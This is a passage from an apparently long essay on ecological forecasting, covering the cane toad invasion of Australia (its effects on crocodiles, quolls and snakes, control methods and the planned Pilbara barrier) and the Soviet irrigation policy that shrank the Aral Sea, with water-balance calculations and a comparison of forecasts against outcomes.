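### Crocodiles, quolls and snakes

Results for freshwater crocodiles differ from place to place. Letnic, Webb and Shine reported in 2008 that toads had killed large numbers of crocodiles in tropical Australia. Four years later, Somaweera and Shine described a "(non) impact" at Lake Argyle, a large reservoir in Western Australia. Richard Shine worked on both studies, and both results may well be right.

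Water supply may explain the difference. *Desiccation Risk Drives the Spatial Ecology of an Invasive Anuran*, a study of toads in semi-desert, concludes that toads are most likely to meet native animals in droughts, when both have to stay near the remaining water. A big reservoir like Lake Argyle does not shrink to a few pools each year as many rivers do, so its crocodiles may avoid the most dangerous months, though this is an inference from research on toads elsewhere.

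Crocodiles also change how they feed. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* compares five waterbodies near Kununurra, where toads had arrived in 2011, with five at Windjana Gorge, which toads had not yet reached. Like Pettit's survey, it compares different places, each at a single stage of the invasion, so some of the difference could come from the places rather than the toads.

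Toads have put the endangered northern quoll, a small spotted marsupial that hunts at night, in greater danger. In 2010 O'Donnell, Webb and Shine reported that quolls trained to dislike the taste of toads survived better. Like the training experiment with monitors, this result links some of the deaths to toads. Part of the quolls' caution is inherited. In breeding experiments that Pettit and colleagues cite, the offspring of quolls from areas with toads were less likely to eat toad flesh than those of quolls from areas without them. A population that survives the first years may therefore become safer with each generation, if enough animals are left to breed.

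Researchers' clearest failed forecast was that toads would severely harm tropical snakes. Laboratory studies had suggested this, but field data from Brown, Phillips and Shine did not support it, as the title of their 2011 paper states. A laboratory test can establish how much poison kills a snake, but deaths in the wild also depend on how often snakes meet toads and whether they try to eat them.

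At least one snake species has changed in body as well as behaviour. Red-bellied black snakes from areas with toads are less likely to attack a toad and less sensitive to its poison than those from toad-free areas. They also have smaller heads, so they cannot swallow the large toads that carry a fatal dose. Phillips and Shine documented these changes in 2004 and 2006, about 70 years after the release. Toads are now less dangerous to this species, although many snakes must have died as it adapted.

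Shine and Phillips judged that scientists had done "an abysmal job" of predicting what the toads would do. The Bureau foresaw no harm to wildlife, while some later biologists expected more harm than occurred.

### Effects on species that do not eat toads

Some native animals benefited. Rodents eat toads, and so do scavenging birds of prey, which have learned to eat the tongue. Others gained because toads killed animals that ate or competed with them. When large monitors disappear, for example, smaller predators can become more common, an effect ecologists call mesopredator release. These smaller predators then eat more prey, and Pettit and colleagues think this could delay the monitors' recovery by leaving them less to eat.

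Some harms did not involve poison. In 2004 Boland reported from observations and experiments that toads compete with rainbow bee-eaters, which breed in burrows, and raid their nests. Toads also interfere with another biological control programme, in which scientists brought dung beetles to Australia to break down cattle dung. In 2013 González-Bernal and colleagues found that cowpats broke down more slowly where there were toads.

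These effects are hard to combine into a single total because the toads affected dung beetles as well as killing predators, and some species declined while others increased. The poisoning of large predators is the best-documented harm and probably the most serious, but the toads' effect on the whole community of species is much less certain.

### Forty years without a survey of the harm

Covacevich and Archer published the first survey of the toad's effects on native vertebrates in 1975, forty years after the release. It took that long probably because wildlife was nobody's responsibility. The people who studied the toad worked for agriculture, and earlier publications dealt mainly with farming. Mungomery wrote about its diet in 1936, Buzacott assured growers in the Bureau's bulletin that it would not poison their fowls, and a 1947 article in the *Agricultural Gazette of NSW* called it an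 enemy of bees.

The deaths were also easy to miss. Poisoned lizards died unseen in the bush, and nobody had counted the lizards beforehand. By the time biologists became interested, the toads had been in the first districts for decades, and anyone who looked there would have found only the animals that could live alongside toads.

Because of this delay, scientists can no longer determine how many predators died in Queensland in the 1930s and 1940s. For the 15 Queensland sites that toads had occupied longest, Pettit and colleagues had to estimate the arrival date from the earliest toad record within 20 kilometres. The studies in which researchers caught monitors before and after the invasion were done further west, where they knew the toads were coming.

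### Why the toads spread faster

By 2007 the toads occupied more than 1.2 million square kilometres. *Cane Toads on Cowpats*, a 2012 study of toads on cattle land, puts their range at about a quarter of the continent. By then they had reached places hotter and seasonally much drier than anywhere in their native range, and their skin had changed in ways that helped them survive there.

The toads also evolved to travel faster. Downie (2023), in an article for the amphibian charity Froglife, cites a 2010 study by Phillips and colleagues on how this happened. In each generation, the toads that travel furthest reach the edge of the range. They find only other fast travellers to mate with there, so their young inherit a tendency to travel from both parents. The best travellers among those young form the next front. This can happen even if faster toads are no more likely to survive, because the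 advance itself sorts the toads by speed.

Phillips and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that toads at the front also had longer legs. According to Pettit and colleagues, later work found that leg length and immune responses did not change steadily from the old populations to the front. Toads from the two ends of the range resembled each other more than they resembled toads from the middle. Longer legs are not enough to explain the increase in the toads' rate of travel, but the evidence for that increase does not depend on any one of these traits.

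Nobody in 1935 could reasonably have predicted how the toads would evolve over many generations as they spread across a continent, and no pen trial would have revealed it. The toad's supporters had praised its adaptability but do not seem to have considered that it might keep adapting.

Ranchers also helped the toads spread. In dry country they pump groundwater into small dams for their cattle, and toads use the same water. In one part of the Northern Territory, according to *Arid habitats intensify sexual conflict in invasive cane toads*, these dams are about five kilometres apart, so a toad halfway between two of them is about 2.5 kilometres from water. Researchers have found toads more than 2.8 kilometres from water in the wet season. Toads can therefore spread from dam to dam across land that would otherwise stop them.

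### Attempts to reduce the damage

The WA Government's *Bold bid to stop southward advance of cane toads to the Pilbara* acknowledges that there is no proven way to eradicate cane toads. Volunteers have collected adults by hand for years, but a single female can lay thousands of eggs, so the survivors soon replace the toads that were removed. *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas* concludes that removing adults has little effect on its own. Removing adults may have a substantial effect if people also destroy the eggs and tadpoles.

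Cane toad tadpoles compete fiercely with others of their own species, partly through chemicals in the water. They find and eat newly laid toad eggs by following the poison the eggs leak, so traps baited with toad poison attract them. Older tadpoles also release a substance that stunts or kills embryos. In *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads*, Crossland, Haramura and colleagues (2012) proposed using these chemicals to control the toads because native species are unlikely to respond to them.

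The toad itself lacked this host specificity. *Field trials of chemical suppression of embryonic cane toads* describes a later step, in which researchers tested the suppressing substance in small, fairly natural ponds and checked whether it discouraged adults from laying eggs there. Such methods can reduce toad numbers in a managed pond, but northern Australia has far too many remote waterholes to treat them all.

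Genetic methods might reach further. Researchers have spent years on engineered viruses and other ways to stop tadpoles from becoming adults, but have not produced a tool that works on a large scale. More recently, a team at Macquarie University in Sydney used gene editing to create tadpoles that never mature, hoping they would stay in the water and keep eating toad eggs. Because these tadpoles could not breed, people would have to keep restocking them. That makes the method laborious but also means people could stop it.

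Taste-aversion training is meant to protect predators rather than remove the toads. Before toads invade an area, conservation workers feed predators enough toad to make them ill but not kill them, so that they refuse the first large toad they meet. The training has worked on wild yellow-spotted monitors, but some lizards trained on toad-flesh sausages later ate toads, so the aversion can fade.

Between 2019 and 2021, as the toads moved through the Fitzroy Valley in Western Australia, researchers tried the training on wild crocodiles. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* describes how they baited four large river sites and left an isolated series of pools unbaited for comparison. The paper concludes that the training can teach wild crocodiles to avoid toads, but a single untreated area is a weak basis for estimating how many crocodiles it saved.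 *Taking the bait* covers the earlier work on delivering baits to crocodiles and monitors in the wild. Training has to happen just before the toads arrive, because it can't help an animal that has already eaten one, and the toads advance every wet season.

### The barrier planned for the Pilbara

The most ambitious current project aims to stop the toads before they enter the Pilbara, a dry mining and cattle region in the north-west. Toads crossed into Western Australia in 2009, and by July 2024 they were less than 150 kilometres from the coastal town of Broome. South of Broome, the Great Sandy Desert comes close to the sea, leaving a narrow, dry corridor. Almost all the permanent water available to toads there is at sites people built for cattle or irrigation. A group at Curtin University in Perth, led by Ben Phillips, who had studied the evolution of the invasion front, wants to keep toads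 out of those sites along a 150-kilometre stretch.

The work mostly involves replacing open dams with concrete tanks and troughs whose sides are too high for a toad to jump. BHP's *Getting the jump on cane toad invasion* (2025) reports that the researchers tested more than 600 toads to find the right height. The best jumper reached 51 centimetres, and for some trough designs a 45-centimetre wall was enough. Toads could still enter the zone in the wet season, but they would dry out and die there when the rain stopped.

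BHP, a mining company that helped to fund the research, says modelling gives the barrier a better than 99 per cent chance of holding for more than 50 years. That figure assumes that people can manage the artificial water points, and it would be less reassuring if toads found other refuges. The researchers planned to test whether toads could survive in irrigated fields and in the burrows of bilbies, which are rabbit-sized marsupials. A landholder who left one trough leaking could also weaken the barrier, so it will need maintenance for as long as there are toads to the north.

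The case for paying for containment before the toads arrive is strong. Thomas (2025), in *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara*, reports a forecast that, without containment, toads would colonise up to 75 per cent of the region within three decades and put 25 native species at risk of serious decline. Judy Dunlop, a Curtin ecologist quoted by Charles Darwin University (2026), says that removing them afterwards would be "virtually impossible" and would cost billions of dollars. The figure of 25 species deserves some caution because earlier predictions about toads have turned out poorly, but the forecast that toads will arrive if nobody stops them is much more reliable.

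In 2024, the state government provided seed money for consultation with Aboriginal landowners, ranchers and mining companies. On 4 November 2026, 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* reported that the project had received its final funding and approval. The researchers expect the toads to reach the zone by 2028, which leaves little time for construction.

A dry corridor can stop only toads that travel on foot. Later in November 2026, searchers removed a cane toad from Adelaide, in a southern state with no wild population, after someone reported seeing one near a wetland. The Queenslander's *Cane toad's removal a 'huge relief' for southern state* (2026) describes it as a hitchhiker. Trucks can also carry toads across the Pilbara zone, so inspectors will have to catch them even if no trough there gives toads water.

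## How Soviet planners decided to let the Aral Sea shrink

The Soviet specialists who expanded irrigation in Central Asia expected the Aral Sea to shrink, and several argued in print that it should, whereas the Queensland entomologists did not foresee that their toads would kill monitor lizards.

### The idea that the sea wasted water

The argument for shrinking the Aral Sea is older than the Soviet Union. In the 1860s the American Civil War caused a worldwide shortage of raw cotton, and Russian industrialists looked to Central Asia for a new supply. *Sea changes* (Wheeler, 2016), a study of the northern Aral region based on fieldwork and Soviet archives, describes how the geographer Aleksandr Voeikov made a scientific case for irrigating Central Asia. In works of 1908 and 1909, Voeikov argued that river water was useful to people only if it evaporated from plants, so water that flowed into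 the sea was wasted. He concluded that people could shrink the sea drastically as long as they put the water to use.

The Tsarist government completed only two major irrigation works, so the idea had little effect on the rivers at first. The Bolsheviks inherited both the idea and the wish for home-grown cotton. *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* (Ellis, 1990) traces their policy to a 1918 decree that water from both rivers should go to cotton. By 1937 the Soviet Union was exporting more cotton than it imported.

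Two years later Usman Yusupov, the first secretary of the Uzbek Communist Party, made the same case to his central committee. Siegelbaum, in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, quotes his complaint that the Amu Darya deposited its water "without benefit into the Aral Sea" while farmland around Samarkand and Bukhara lacked water. Yusupov wanted to "bridle" both rivers. Wheeler reads the speech as using Voeikov's theory to serve a patriotic socialism, and Yusupov did also promise higher living standards. The Great Fergana Canal opened the same year. Its builders had only rudimentary technology, and much of the water seeped away or evaporated before it reached the fields.

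For Voeikov and Yusupov, evaporation from a cotton leaf was production, and evaporation from the sea was a loss.

### Who planned and built the expansion

Irrigation grew much faster after the Second World War. The government began promoting large-scale land reclamation in 1949, according to *The Death of the Aral Sea* (Morris, 1990), which summarises a 1989 article in the Moscow magazine *Novy Mir*. Work on the Karakum Canal started in 1954, and water from the Amu Darya entered it in 1956. The canal eventually ran 1,300 kilometres west into the desert of Turkmenistan, and none of its water reaches the Aral.

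Micklin's 1988 *Science* article, *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, names the Karakum Canal as the most important single cause of the fall in the sea's inflow. The canal's annual intake rose from less than one cubic kilometre to more than 14. But in *The Water Management Crisis in Soviet Central Asia* (Micklin, 1991), he put the recent intake at 12 cubic kilometres and said the canal probably accounted for no more than 10 to 12 per cent of the water consumed in the basin. It was the largest of many schemes, but the others together consumed far more. He thought Turkmen engineers were right to object when people blamed them for the whole disaster.

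In September 1962 the All-Union Design, Surveying and Research Institute, one of the design institutes that drew up the plans, forecast that the cultivated area in the Aral basin would double and that irrigating it would take more than 70 cubic kilometres of water a year, up from 40. The institute promised twice as much cotton and rice and four times as much meat. *Fate of the Aral Sea* (Sokolov, 1987), an article for a Soviet literary newspaper, reported that planners had based the development of an entire region on these promises. By the mid-1980s, according to the article, the irrigated area had grown by only half but was taking 90 cubic kilometres of water a year.

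Minvodkhoz, the Ministry of Land Reclamation and Water Management in Moscow, directed the programme. Morris reports that at the end of the 1960s it ordered the Central Asian republics to take more water from the rivers for irrigation, and that it received billions of rubles for its cotton project. The republics' leaders cooperated willingly. Wheeler argues that Soviet officials gained power by enlarging the assets under their control, which in Central Asia they could do most easily by building more canals and farms. Close ties between the republics' leaders and Moscow kept the investment coming under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982.

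The decision to let the sea shrink was therefore more a long series of approvals than a single order. As in Queensland, the people who promoted the project also judged whether it was worth the harm.

### Why earlier irrigation had not lowered the sea

People have irrigated land along these rivers for about 3,000 years. Irrigation covered more than 3 million hectares in 1900 and about 5 million by 1960, when it consumed about 40 cubic kilometres of water a year. Yet the sea's level varied by less than a metre between 1910, when regular measurements began, and 1960.

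According to Micklin, the two rivers collected an average of 111 cubic kilometres of water a year in the mountains. Even without irrigation, only about half of this would have reached the sea. The rest would have soaked into the ground, evaporated on the way across the desert, or been taken up by the reeds and thickets of the deltas. When farmers took water upstream, the spring floods became smaller and covered less of the flood plain. The delta lakes and thickets shrank and so lost less water to the air. Most of the water farmers took came at the expense of the deltas, and new drainage ditches returned some irrigation water to the rivers, so the sea received nearly as much as before.

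These savings reached their limit in the 1960s, because little more water could be saved in the deltas. The new schemes also needed more water than the old ones. In the Golodnaya (Hungry) Steppe beside the Syr Darya, irrigation water had to fill the pores of huge areas of dry soil. New reservoirs also had to be filled, and then lost water to evaporation. Farmers used extra water to flush salt out of their fields, and many of the new drains emptied into desert hollows, where the water evaporated.

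Siegelbaum writes that Soviet scientists noticed the eastern part of the Amu Darya delta drying out in the late 1950s, before the sea began to fall. Anyone who looked only at the fifty years of records of the sea's level would have concluded that irrigation did the sea no harm.

### What the water balance showed in advance

Planners had good reason to know that the sea depended on its rivers. *The Aral Sea* (Micklin, Aladin and colleagues, 2020) describes several earlier retreats, some of them caused by people. In 1221 Genghis Khan's forces wrecked the irrigation works on the lower Amu Darya, and the river turned west towards the Caspian Sea. The Russian geographer Lev Berg wrote about this episode in 1908, the same year Voeikov proposed shrinking the sea on purpose.

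The size of the retreat was also easy to estimate, since the stable area of a lake with no outlet is its inflow divided by the net depth of evaporation. Micklin's 1988 article lists the sea's average gains and losses for three periods. Between 1926 and 1960, the sea lost 64.1 cubic kilometres a year to evaporation and gained 8.2 from rain, a net loss of 55.9. Over a surface of 65,780 square kilometres, that is a net depth of 0.850 metres a year. The rivers brought in 55.2 cubic kilometres a year, enough at that rate of evaporation to sustain a sea of about 65,000 square kilometres, almost exactly its real size.

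The table shows the same calculation for the later periods. The first three columns of figures come from Micklin's data, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Period | Average area (km²) | River inflow (km³ a year) | Evaporation less rain (km³ a year) | Net depth of evaporation (m a year) | Area the inflow could sustain (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–60 | 65,780 | 55.2 | 55.9 | 0.850 | 65,000 |
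| 1960–70 | 64,470 | 42.8 | 54.9 | 0.852 | 50,300 |
| 1970–85 | 53,660 | 16.3 | 49.6 | 0.924 | 17,600 |

In the last period, the sea was about three times as large as its rivers could sustain, so most of the shrinkage was still to come. From 1981 to 1985, inflow averaged only 5.2 cubic kilometres a year, enough to sustain a sea of about 5,600 square kilometres at the same rate of evaporation. Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea* gives a similar figure of about 6,000.

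These area estimates leave out groundwater inflow, which Micklin put at 3 to 4 cubic kilometres a year. Including it would raise the estimate from 5,600 square kilometres to between 9,000 and 10,000. Groundwater made little difference while the rivers were bringing in more than 50 cubic kilometres a year, but it matters a great deal once they have almost stopped. Hydrologists could reasonably disagree about how much of the sea would finally remain, but they had no reasonable grounds to doubt that it would shrink.

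Even without the later figures, the planners of the early 1960s could have made the calculation from the earlier ones. The design institute's 1962 forecast implied that irrigation would take at least another 30 cubic kilometres a year. Its starting figure of 40 matches Micklin's estimate of the water that irrigation consumed in 1960, so the institute was probably counting water that would not return to the rivers. If the extra 30 all came out of the sea's inflow, about 25 cubic kilometres a year would remain, enough to sustain some 30,000 square kilometres, less than half the sea's area. The deltas might have absorbed part of the loss, and the sea would then have shrunk somewhat less.

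A planner could estimate the speed of the sea's decline in the same way. In the 1960s the sea lost 12.2 cubic kilometres a year more than it gained. That equals 19 centimetres a year across its surface, or nearly two metres over the decade, which is about how far the sea level fell. A lake this large takes decades to settle at its new size, so most of the loss would come long after the officials who approved the canals had received credit for the cotton.

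### The value of a cubic metre of water

The planners predicted the shrinkage. Micklin reports that during the planning of the 1950s and 1960s, a number of experts in water management and desert development considered it worthwhile. They compared the income from irrigated farming with the sea's tangible economic benefits, such as its fish (the commercial catch in 1957 was 48,000 tonnes), and concluded that a cubic metre of river water would bring far more value in irrigation than in the sea. They expected farms and other users eventually to take all the inflow and reduce the Aral to a residual brine lake, which they thought both desirable and inevitable.

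Micklin cites several Soviet works for these views, including B. Fedorovich's 1958 book *Deserts Given Water*, a 1967 article by V. N. Kunin and a 1969 volume from the Institute of Geography, edited by S. Yu. Geller. The earliest of these appeared four years after work on the Karakum Canal began. These works are good evidence of what experts believed during the expansion, but weaker evidence of why the government started it.

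Wheeler found the same reasoning in a 1971 resolution on "the problem of the Aral Sea" by the bureau of a scientific council. Its members expected "radical changes" in shipping, fish stocks, muskrat-breeding and livestock-herding, but concluded that the benefits of irrigation far exceeded these losses. Wheeler uses the resolution to illustrate how officials justified a policy that suited them, without suggesting that the resolution itself had much influence. He points out that the council described the damage as still to come, although the sea had been falling for a decade. The council also did not mention the rising salinity, which turned out to harm the fish even more than the loss of water did.

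The council did mention the effect on "the nature of the surrounding territories", but only as a factor that economists could not measure directly, and it gave this no weight in its conclusion. Comparing values per cubic metre left out much else:

- the sea's moderating effect on summer heat and winter cold, and its role in keeping up the water table around the shore
- salt and dust from the exposed bed
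- drinking water and health
- wild plants and animals, other than those people sold
- the harm that irrigation did to the farmland itself, where poor drainage left salt in the soil
- the water that never reached a crop.

Water losses alone made the comparison misleading. In the early 1980s, only about 60 per cent of the water withdrawn for irrigation in the basin was used productively in the fields, the lowest proportion in the Soviet Union. Much of the rest evaporated or ended up in desert hollows instead of irrigating cotton or replenishing the sea.

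A single value per cubic metre also averages out large differences. A cubic metre used on good, well-drained land may earn a great deal, while the next, used on poor land at the end of a leaking canal, may earn very little. The harm also varies, because each further loss of fresh water brings the sea closer to being too salty for its fish. To decide whether to build another canal, planners needed to know how much the next cubic metre would earn and how much harm diverting it would do, rather than the average for all the water.

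Still, the planners' judgement that cotton was worth more than fish was not absurd, and later estimates suggest that they could have defended much of the irrigation on purely financial grounds. The Soviet irrigation specialists V. Dukhovnyy and P. Razakov estimated that restoring the sea to its old size would require giving up 60 per cent of the irrigated land and 18 to 20 billion rubles a year. A Soviet magazine article of 1986 put the annual losses around the sea at 1.5 to 2 billion rubles. Both estimates are open to question, since Dukhovnyy directed an irrigation research institute and the magazine did not explain its figure. Nor can any sum in rubles properly represent illness or the loss of a home.

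There was also a humane argument for letting the sea shrink. Polad Polad-Zade, a deputy minister for water management construction, told Ellis that the government could halve the irrigated area at once, but asked what the people who worked that land would then do and eat. Over 90 per cent of the basin's harvest came from irrigated land.

The waste is much harder to defend. Wheeler argues that even on the planners' own terms, improving the existing canals would have made more sense than building new ones, which brought falling returns. By Micklin's figures, raising efficiency from 60 per cent to between 74 and 80 would have let farmers irrigate the same land in 1980 with 23 to 30 cubic kilometres less water. The rivers would have gained somewhat less, because some of the water that leaks from canals drains back to the rivers. But farms paid nothing for water, and officials gained more from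 building new systems than from repairing old ones.

### The salt crust and the climate

The experts who favoured the trade also largely dismissed the risk of serious environmental harm around the shrunken sea.

The most obvious danger was salt. In 1960 the Aral held an estimated 10 billion tonnes of it, more than half sodium chloride (common salt). Micklin takes this estimate from the volume Geller edited, which is also his source for the view that little salt would blow onto farmland. The specialists knew how much salt there was, but their confidence depended on two assumptions about how it would settle.

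The specialists assumed that as the sea began to dry, it would leave only calcium carbonate and calcium sulphate on the exposed bed. These salts crumble easily and the wind can carry them, but they do little harm to plants. The sodium salts, which are much more toxic to crops, would settle later, when the remaining water was saltier. By then, they thought, sodium chloride would form a hard crust and hold those salts in place. Some optimists suggested farming the dry seabed.

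Both assumptions had to hold, because if sodium salts settled early or the crust did not form, the wind could carry salt onto the fields for which the planners were sacrificing the sea. Sodium salts did settle early, and by the late 1970s scientists had found no sign of the crust.

The specialists could have checked this sooner. By 1971 the sea had already uncovered about 7,800 square kilometres of its bed, where anyone could have examined which salts were present and whether they were loose. The paper that Micklin cites against the crust, by V. M. Borovskiy, dates from 1978. No greyback beetles were flying when the Queensland Bureau released its toads, but the Soviet specialists had a growing area of exposed seabed to test and decades before their policy would be complete.

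Experts were equally confident about the climate. In his 1967 article, Kunin claimed that the sea had little or no effect on the climate of the surrounding land, so its shrinkage would make no perceptible difference beyond the shore. A large body of water usually cools the land around it in summer and warms it in winter. Later research found that the Aral's effect extended tens of kilometres inland on most sides and 200 to 300 kilometres to the south and southwest, an area that included the cotton fields of the Amu Darya delta.

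All these forecasts favoured the policy. If the salt stayed where it was and the climate did not change, the sea was worth little more than its fish, and the comparison of values per cubic metre left out little. An error in the forecasts would therefore make the sea look less valuable than it was.

### What became of the warnings

Some scientists disagreed. Micklin writes that planners ignored the few who warned of serious consequences, and Morris says that several predicted the shrinkage itself. According to Wheeler, fish biologists were among those who tried to defend the sea. These accounts give more detail about the warnings than about the people who made them, and no Soviet critic of the time is as well known as Walter Froggatt, who opposed the cane toad.

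According to fishing industry documents, the vice-chairman of the economic council for South Kazakhstan reported in 1962 that less fresh water was reaching the sea. Scientists expected catches in its northern part to fall from 21,300 tonnes to 15,800 by 1966. The vice-chairman blamed fisheries managers for failing to restore the stocks, and told them to build artificial spawning grounds, introduce new species and mechanise the fleet. He did not mention irrigation. Wheeler explains that officials responsible for the fishery could not openly complain about irrigation policy.

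The problem reached the top of the Soviet government in 1965, when the Presidium of the Council of Ministers passed a resolution on preserving the Aral fishery. The resolution called for a water plan for the whole basin that would take the fishing industry's interests into account. Such a study might have tested the case for expanding irrigation, but the plan was slow to appear, and withdrawals kept growing in the meantime. The fishery had little political weight because its catch was a tiny part of the Soviet total and the fisheries ministry in Moscow could send its fleets to the oceans instead.

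Raushan Tuliagakov, a novelist from the region, later told Ellis that people had known of the problem since 1960 but "were not allowed to speak out". By then Tuliagakov was campaigning to save the sea, and claiming foresight was much easier in 1990 than in 1960. However, the 1962 report supports the claim about silence, because its author described the loss of fresh water in detail but avoided naming the cause. *Lessons of the Aral Sea Disaster* (2012) goes further and argues that once leaders proposed an idea, the Soviet system made it an unassailable truth, even for many people who could see it was foolish.

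Open criticism became common only in the 1980s. In June 1986, the Uzbek geographers Akramov and Rafiqov (1986) predicted a salt desert by 2010 in *The Aral Asks for Help* and proposed practical remedies. By then, almost no river water was reaching the sea. Froggatt's warning had at least led to a temporary ban on further toad releases, but the Soviet critics could not appeal to any authority independent of the government and its plan.

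### How much the planners understood

Historians and geographers disagree about whether the planners foresaw the damage. Edelstein (2012) argues in *Disaster by Design* that they chose the region for irrigated cotton knowing that the sea would dry up, desert would spread and salt would accumulate. Edelstein's evidence that the choice was deliberate includes the cost–benefit analysis that valued the fishery at a fraction of the potential cotton crop.

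Micklin concluded in 1988 that the processes of ecological change were not "carefully evaluated nor clearly understood" when planners made the decisions. Similarly, *The Disappearing Aral Sea* says that planners recognised that irrigation would harm the sea but did not anticipate the dust storms, the falling crop yields or the damage to people's health. Morris goes furthest, saying that planners did not consider the effect on the sea at all.

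Morris's claim may be true of the Minvodkhoz order she describes, but it cannot be true of Soviet planning in general, because experts had published their case for shrinking the sea and the Council of Ministers had discussed the fishery. Edelstein is right that the sea's shrinkage was an accepted side effect.

The published forecasts suggest that the planners did not understand the other consequences of the shrinkage. People who expected toxic salt to blow off the seabed would hardly have proposed planting crops on it. The cost–benefit analysis does not show that they understood these consequences either, because it left most of them out. Some experts may have shaped their forecasts to suit the policy, but a historian would need evidence of their private beliefs to show that. On the consequences of the shrinkage, Micklin's conclusion fits the evidence better than Edelstein's.

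In the 1950s and 1960s, the planners did not foresee the salt storms or the change in climate. This does not excuse them, because colleagues had warned them and they could have inspected the exposed seabed. They missed these side effects partly because they preferred the forecasts that supported their plans.

In 1975 cosmonauts saw major dust storms rising from the dry bed, and a government commission forecast that the sea would end as a small, very salty remnant. Planners nevertheless kept expanding irrigation. *Asia's Environments* (2021) notes that the area under cotton grew well into the 1980s, and by Micklin's later figures the irrigated area in the basin rose from about 6 million hectares in 1980 to about 7.5 million in 1989. The officials who approved this growth could no longer claim that the dust was unforeseen, and they had come to accept it along with the loss of the sea.

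Planners could keep postponing a change of course partly because they hoped for more water from elsewhere. A design institute under Minvodkhoz had prepared plans for a canal to carry water 2,500 kilometres from Siberian rivers to the Amu Darya, starting with 27 cubic kilometres a year. Micklin explains in a later study of the project that planners wanted the water first for more irrigation and only second for the sea. The government stopped work on the canal in August 1986 and then gave Minvodkhoz the task of reviving the Aral.

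## What happened to the Aral Sea, compared with the forecasts

By the summer of 2018, the Aral Sea had lost 86 per cent of its area and 93 per cent of its water, and had split into five lakes. Two forecasts are specific enough to compare with measurements. The Soviet government commission of 1975 predicted the sea's level and salinity for 1990, and in 1988 Micklin published forecasts for 2000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

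*Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* (Sherwood, 2023) gives the commission's forecast and the measurements for 1990. For the years around 2000, the table uses Sherwood's estimate of volume, the level and area from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), and the salinity from Micklin and colleagues. The 2018 figures are also from Micklin and colleagues, and the 2021 figures are from the Central Asia Program.

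| Date | Level (m) | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salinity (g per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, measured | 53.4 | 68,000 | 1,090 | 10 |
| 1987, measured | 40.5 | 41,000 | 374 | 27 |
| 1990, forecast in 1975 | 46.3 | – | – | 18 |
| 1990, measured | 38 | – | – | 30 |
| 2000, forecast in 1988 | 33 | 23,400 | 162 | 35 |
| About 2000, measured | 31 (2002) | Under half of 1960 (2002) | About 220 (1998) | 60–70 (southern sea) |
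| 2018, measured | 42 (north), 23–27 (south) | 9,668 | 79 | 7 (north), over 150 (western basin) |
| 2021, measured | – | – | 64 | 10–14 (north), 170 (western basin) |

The commission's forecast implied that the sea would fall by about 2 metres between 1976 and 1990, but it fell by about 10. According to Sherwood, the commission had assumed improvements in irrigation efficiency that nobody carried out. ILEC's *Northern Aral Sea* reports that the fall accelerated from an average of 27 centimetres a year in 1961–74 to 71 in 1975–86 and 88 in 1986–90. An official who trusted the forecast in the late 1970s would have thought there was much more time to act than there was.

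Micklin's forecast was roughly right about the level and volume but much too low on salinity. In 1987 the sea contained about 10 billion tonnes of dissolved salt (374 cubic kilometres at 27 grams per litre), nearly as much as in 1960. Micklin's figures for 2000 imply less than 6 billion tonnes. If all the salt had stayed dissolved in the volume he forecast, the salinity would have been 62 grams per litre, within the range scientists later found in the southern sea. A working group of the United Nations Environment Programme, which had figures up to 1991, came closer than Micklin, forecasting 65 to 70 grams per litre.

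The simple equation for the area of a terminal lake has also proved accurate. River inflow averaged 8.8 cubic kilometres a year between 1992 and 2011. At the evaporation rate of 1970–85, that inflow would sustain a lake of about 9,500 square kilometres, or about 13,000 with groundwater included. The actual area in June 2018 was 9,668 square kilometres. The close match is partly luck, since the area had been below 7,000 in 2014, but the equation does predict the loss of most of the sea.

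### Salt from the seabed and from the rivers

By 1987 the sea had exposed 27,000 square kilometres of its bed, much of it covered in salt. The wind carried off large amounts of this salt, although some experts had expected a hard crust to hold it in place. Soviet researchers whom Micklin cites estimated that 43 million tonnes a year blew away and settled over 150,000 to 200,000 square kilometres. Satellite images from 1975 to 1981 showed 29 large storms, 60 per cent of which moved southwest over the farmland of the Amu Darya delta.

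The researchers expected the amount of salt to decline slightly by 2000 as the loose material ran out. Micklin and colleagues report that storms have since become more frequent and intense because more of the seabed is dry, but they give no newer figure for the amount of salt.

Spread evenly, 43 million tonnes comes to 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare a year. Irrigation probably brought more than that to the fields. The World Bank economists Tarr and Trushin report in *Did the Desire for Cotton Self-Sufficiency Lead to the Aral Sea Environmental Disaster?* that the river water contained no more than 1 gram of salt per litre in the 1960s and 2 to 3 grams downstream by 2000. In 1987 farms withdrew an average of 13,700 cubic metres of water per hectare. Even at 1 gram per litre, and allowing for leaks, that much water brings roughly 10 tonnes of salt to each hectare a year, and removing it takes good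 drainage.

Most of the salt in the cotton fields probably came through the canals or rose from the ground below, and would have been there even if the sea had stayed full. Windblown salt can still do serious harm, because it is especially toxic to plants in flower and also lands on unirrigated pasture.

### The collapse of the fishery

By the 1950s, fishery experts had seen that the planned irrigation would make the sea too salty for its fish, so they decided to introduce species that could tolerate salt. According to Micklin and colleagues, the plan was to establish plankton first, then bottom-dwelling food animals, and only then fish, but the people who carried it out were careless. An attempt to introduce mullet from the Caspian Sea in 1954–56 failed and brought in several unwanted fish. An introduced shrimp competed with a native crustacean and ate it, and the crustacean had disappeared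 by 1973. Baltic herring, which the experts introduced deliberately, helped to reduce the zooplankton so sharply that the herring starved in large numbers.

Salinity rose fastest in the shallow waters where fish spawned, and passed 14 grams per litre there between 1965 and 1967. In the open sea, adult fish began to grow more slowly when salinity reached 12 grams per litre in 1971. By the mid-1970s, although the sea still had more than four-fifths of its original area, salinity had passed 14 grams per litre and the native fish could no longer reproduce, and the commercial fishery had ended by 1981.

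According to Micklin, a reported 60,000 jobs depended directly or indirectly on the fishery in the 1950s. The canneries at Aralsk and Muynak survived for a time on fish brought from as far away as the Pacific. The shore was 10 kilometres from Muynak in 1970, 40 in 1980 and 70 in 1995, according to Siegelbaum. More than 40,000 people left the districts east and northeast of the sea.

### The deltas, the climate and the wells

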